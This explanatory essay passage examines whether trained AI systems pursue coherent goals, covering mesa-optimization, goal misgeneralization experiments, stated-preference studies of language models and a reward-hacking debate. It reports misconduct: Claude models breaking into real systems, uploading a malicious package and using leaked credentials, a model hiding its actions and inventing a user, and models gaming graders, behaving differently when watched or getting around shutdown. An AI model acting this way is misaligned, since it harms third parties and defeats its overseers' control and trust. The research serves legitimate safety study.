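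### Two objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguished a system's purpose from its goal. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, because someone searched through possible designs for one that would do that, but the cap has no goal because it doesn't search for anything itself. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This definition is close to the strictest reading of "maximizes utility", in which a program contains a utility function and uses it to choose.

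A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. The network it produces could also be an optimizer, for example if training produced a planning procedure. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Programmers write the base objective, which is the score used in training, but they don't write the mesa-objective, which is whatever the network searches for.

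Suppose an agent earns a point for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things earn the same score in every training maze. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, they go to different places. The developers cannot tell from the training scores which kind of agent they have.

Hubinger and colleagues named two problems that match the two gaps in the textbook model. Outer alignment means making the training score agree with what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the learned objective agree with the training score.

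Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioral objective, the objective an observer would infer from what a system does. Even a brick has one, by the same construction that gives Shah's twitching robot a utility function. They expect the behavioral objective to be more informative for a system that searches internally. But in a footnote they acknowledge assuming that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, and they consider it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

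Evolution is the best-known illustration that Hubinger and colleagues give, though they offer it only as an analogy. Evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes, yet it produced humans, who pursue goals of their own and sometimes decide not to have children. The analogy shows that a selection process can produce agents whose goals differ from what it selects for, but not how often machine learning will do so.

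### What a reward does to a network

Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box assumes an agent that values its reward signal. Alex Turner disputed that assumption for trained systems in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing its task when it can have only one. An agent trained to find pizza, for example, would have to choose the reward over the pizza. Turner strongly doubted that reinforcement learning would produce such agents.

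The doubt that trained systems pursue what they were scored on comes from how the simplest training methods work. Suppose a cleaner on a dirty square is equally likely to suck or to move on, and sucking earns a reward of 1 while moving on earns nothing. One such method, REINFORCE, makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. With a learning rate of 1, the first reward raises the probability of sucking from 50 to about 62 percent, and the second raises it to about 71 percent. The reward sets the size of these adjustments, but the cleaner never perceives it. If the operator disconnects the reward after training, the cleaner keeps sucking up dirt.

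On this account, a reward strengthens whatever produced it, so a cleaner that has never used a delusion box has never had that behavior strengthened. If it has learned to pursue clean floors, it also has a reason to avoid the box, because using the box would leave the floors dirty.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to "model-free" methods like this one, which adjust a policy without learning to predict the results of actions. According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern Branwen had objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some systems plan, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, which looks ahead for moves likely to lead to a win. A cleaner that learned to predict its reward and chose actions based on that prediction would use a delusion box as soon as it learned what the box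 did. It would be close to the textbook agent with an internalized performance measure.

Both sides can agree that the training algorithm optimizes reward. They disagree about which trained policies will also do so. Language models are a hard case because developers often train them with model-free methods, but the models can write out plans and have learned a lot about how people grade them. The reward hacking studies don't settle the disagreement. A model that looks up a bug fix has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it has not necessarily sought reward for its own sake.

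### The coin, the cheese and the keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the experiments in which the CoinRun agent ran past a coin that had been moved. Goal misgeneralization means that a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues something other than what its reward measured. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward function had no error to exploit. Unlike the CoastRunners boat, the CoinRun agent scored badly on its own training reward once the coin was moved.

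Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in three other games.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89 percent of the time (102 trials) |
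| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the last game, each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns a reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version in which some levels have 3 keys and 10 chests and others have 10 keys and 3 chests. In levels with 3 keys, every key is useful, so an agent that pursues keys for their own sake loses little reward. In levels with 10 keys, seven are useless. If each takes 10 steps to fetch and the discount rate is 0.99, fetching all seven before opening the last chest cuts the value of that chest by about half.

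Bostrom predicted that agents would gather resources because resources serve their goals. The agent in this game kept gathering keys after they were no longer useful, whereas an agent that maximized the number of chests it opened would have stopped. Collecting keys had led to reward so regularly in training that the agent pursued keys as an end in themselves. A system could therefore learn to seek resources without reasoning about what they are for.

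More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go after it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) used an agent that kept learning in the new levels without receiving any rewards, and reported that it generalized to the coin. The first two remedies depend on designers knowing which features to vary, which is easy with one coin and a wall but much harder when nobody knows what a system has learned to look for.

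It is less clear that the CoinRun agent had a goal at all. Its network had one output that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and the training method used the second to adjust the first. The estimate was highest near the end wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made that wall passable. The agent walked through it all 114 times it got there and kept moving right, away from where the estimate was highest. An agent that chose actions by maximizing that estimate would have stayed at the wall.

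Langosco and colleagues also applied the 2018 test for telling agents from devices to sample paths through a small grid. The test assigned a probability of more than 99.9 percent that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent. For a path that followed memorized moves and got stuck from a new starting point, the probability was about 7 percent. Going capably to the wrong place therefore counts as goal-directed by this test. But the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. The experiments establish that a correct reward doesn't determine what a system will pursue outside training, but not that the system contains a search process aimed at a wrong objective.

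### Preferences that language models state

Language models can answer questions about what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which state of the world each would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome that varies randomly around an average:

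P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has an average utility of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 84 percent of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25 percent that coin tosses would produce. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

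These results match the maximizer model more closely than those of any other experiment, though they concern only models' stated preferences. They fit the reading on which an observer can describe choices with a utility function. The function has some content here because it covers named outcomes instead of whole histories. But the method could not detect incomplete preferences of the kind Thornley describes, because a model that had to answer "A" or "B" could not leave two options unranked. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively the model chose.

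Another of their results fits the textbook model less well. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums later, and found that a hyperbolic curve closely described GPT-4o's answers. On such a curve, a sum n months away might be worth 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its face value. Then $1,000 now beats $1,150 in two months, which is worth about $958. But if both sums are a year further away, the larger is worth about $479 and the smaller about $455. An agent that kept to this curve would plan to wait for the larger sum, then take the smaller one when the time came. A constant discount rate, as in a Markov decision process, never causes such a reversal.

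The models' preferences give mixed support to predictions about power and goal preservation. Larger models gave lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gains coercive power. Models moderately favored other kinds of power, with no trend by size. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own preferences, much as Omohundro would have predicted. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean current models actively resist such changes.

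Other researchers found that models' answers depend on how the question is put. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) gave models moral dilemmas with six possible actions, and found inconsistencies that a single phrasing of each dilemma would have hidden. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the deployment setting reshapes a model's preferences, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had treated leftover inconsistencies as random variation. Mazeika and colleagues themselves inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, but noted that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly.

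*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) looked for a similar problem when models judge what a user would want. Suppose a model estimates that a traveler values one hotel at $200 and another at $150. If the first costs $180 and the second $100, the model should recommend the second, which leaves the traveler $50 better off instead of $20. Across six models and examples involving flights, apartments and hotels, different types of question produced persistently different answers. Because the models were judging another person's preferences, the results are evidence of how consistently a model can apply a utility function, not of whether it has one of its own.

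Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' stated preferences motivate them. They first reproduced the consistent choices, then offered models outcomes they ranked highly in return for good work. They concluded that consistent preferences in such choices are not evidence that the preferences act as incentives or affect behavior elsewhere. An agent that maximized the fitted utility would be expected to work harder for a better prize. Even such an agent might not improve if it already worked as well as it could or did not expect to receive the prize. Still, the result makes a consistent ranking an unsafe basis for predicting what a model will do.

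### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A system that pursues a wrong goal should tend to fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study whether models fail through wrong goals or through inconsistency. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

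Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". In programming tasks, they scored each test 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model fails a test every time, its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is zero. If it passes half the time, its squared bias and variance are both 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 50 percent.

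Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models of several sizes from the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, programming and questions about safety. In every setting, the errors became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Since models reason longer about harder questions, they also compared long and short runs on the same question. The long runs were less consistent even though they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions and tended to fail less consistently on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

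In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error). The networks learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably over many steps. The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

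That conclusion goes beyond the measurements. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum user called RobertM objects that the paper switches between its technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. Simple arithmetic supports the objection. A model that passes a test 90 percent of the time has an error of 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 90 percent. For a single test, the measure equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from 50 to 90 percent becomes more "incoherent". This makes comparisons between weaker and stronger models hard to interpret. It can't by itself explain the result about long reasoning, since the long and short runs were about equally accurate.

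*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion. One reason is that a model with a constant aim can produce varied results. A coding model might look for a leaked answer on every attempt and find a different part of it each time. A model can also make the same error every time without having a goal, as when it always misremembers a date.

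Hägele and colleagues also believed that their tasks had no serious scoring errors. They worry that where the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. Their study is therefore poor evidence against reward exploitation, but better evidence against assuming that a model capable of long tasks will pursue one objective steadily. When they repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every sample, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference.

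### Models that entered real systems

Some failures have been more persistent. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents covered seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

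In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most programmers use to install Python software. To get the email address it needed, it first tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

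To finish an exercise, Mythos 5 looked for money, accounts and access, much as Omohundro's chess robot would rob banks to win more games. Every step served that exercise, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents. The behavior fits Bostrom's looser picture of a planner that gathers useful means, and it doesn't require a utility function or a goal that lasts beyond the task.

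Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In its first report, in July, Anthropic took such statements as a sign that the models believed their targets were part of the exercise. The company withdrew that claim in September, after rerunning the model from points in the original record with altered evidence. Clearer signs of a real environment made the model more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that were shown the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

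The textbook agent keeps its beliefs separate from its utilities, so it doesn't judge a fact less likely because the fact would get in the way of its goals. Anthropic's description of "biased reasoning" therefore counts against the textbook model. The behavior alone is weaker evidence, because a maximizer that gave a little weight to outside harm could also continue until harm was almost certain. The written reasoning suggests a different explanation, but Anthropic found weak signs that this reasoning sometimes failed to match the AI system's internal state.

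The other incidents don't fit a single pattern. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realized the target was real, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that a company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. It was much less likely to proceed when given added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In a simulated version of the main incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some reinforcement learning records, but it didn't become more common during training, so the company could not trace it to a particular reward.

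Two months later Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and put the risk at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, summarizes his reasoning that training gives models an incentive to score highly instead of teaching them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

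Christiano's example was a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model posted malicious code, hid what it had done from the software's maintainer, and invented a user to argue that its request was reasonable. Anthropic had found no attempts at concealment in its own four cases. Christiano also said in an interview, Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that better graders and fixes for reward hacks should help for the next few generations of models. He thought no current approach had a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

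Training on scores doesn't by itself lead to a takeover. By Hubinger and colleagues' distinction, a flawed score could instead produce a collection of bad habits. The forecast depends on systems learning to pursue objectives far beyond a single task. The incidents make part of that more plausible, since they involved hours of capable planning and, in the institute's test, deception, but they don't establish whether future training will produce the longer-lasting objectives.

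### Behavior with several explanations

A coding model that copies a leaked answer could have a habit of looking for answers, an aim of passing the tests, or an aim of getting reward. All three earn the same score in training. They lead to different predictions elsewhere:

| Situation | Habit of looking for answers | Aim of passing the tests | Aim of getting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer is available | Copies it | Copies it | Copies it |
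| The available answer is wrong, and the model can check | Copies it | Works on the problem | Works on the problem |
| The model can set its own reward without passing the tests | Ignores the chance | Ignores the chance | Takes it |

Researchers could create the last two situations, but a model might recognize them as tests. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's warning that systems already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator is looking for. A model that wanted reward might not take it if it suspected it was being watched. The tests in which models got around a shutdown are also hard to interpret, because the models may have been trying to keep running or may have been confused by their instructions.

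Mazeika and colleagues trained simple predictors to read an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity, and the predictors were more accurate for larger models. But a network can contain information that doesn't guide its choices. The CoinRun agent's estimate of future reward, for example, didn't guide its choice to walk through the wall. To find out whether a model acts on a fitted utility, researchers would have to change its internal representation and see whether the model's choices in real tasks also change.
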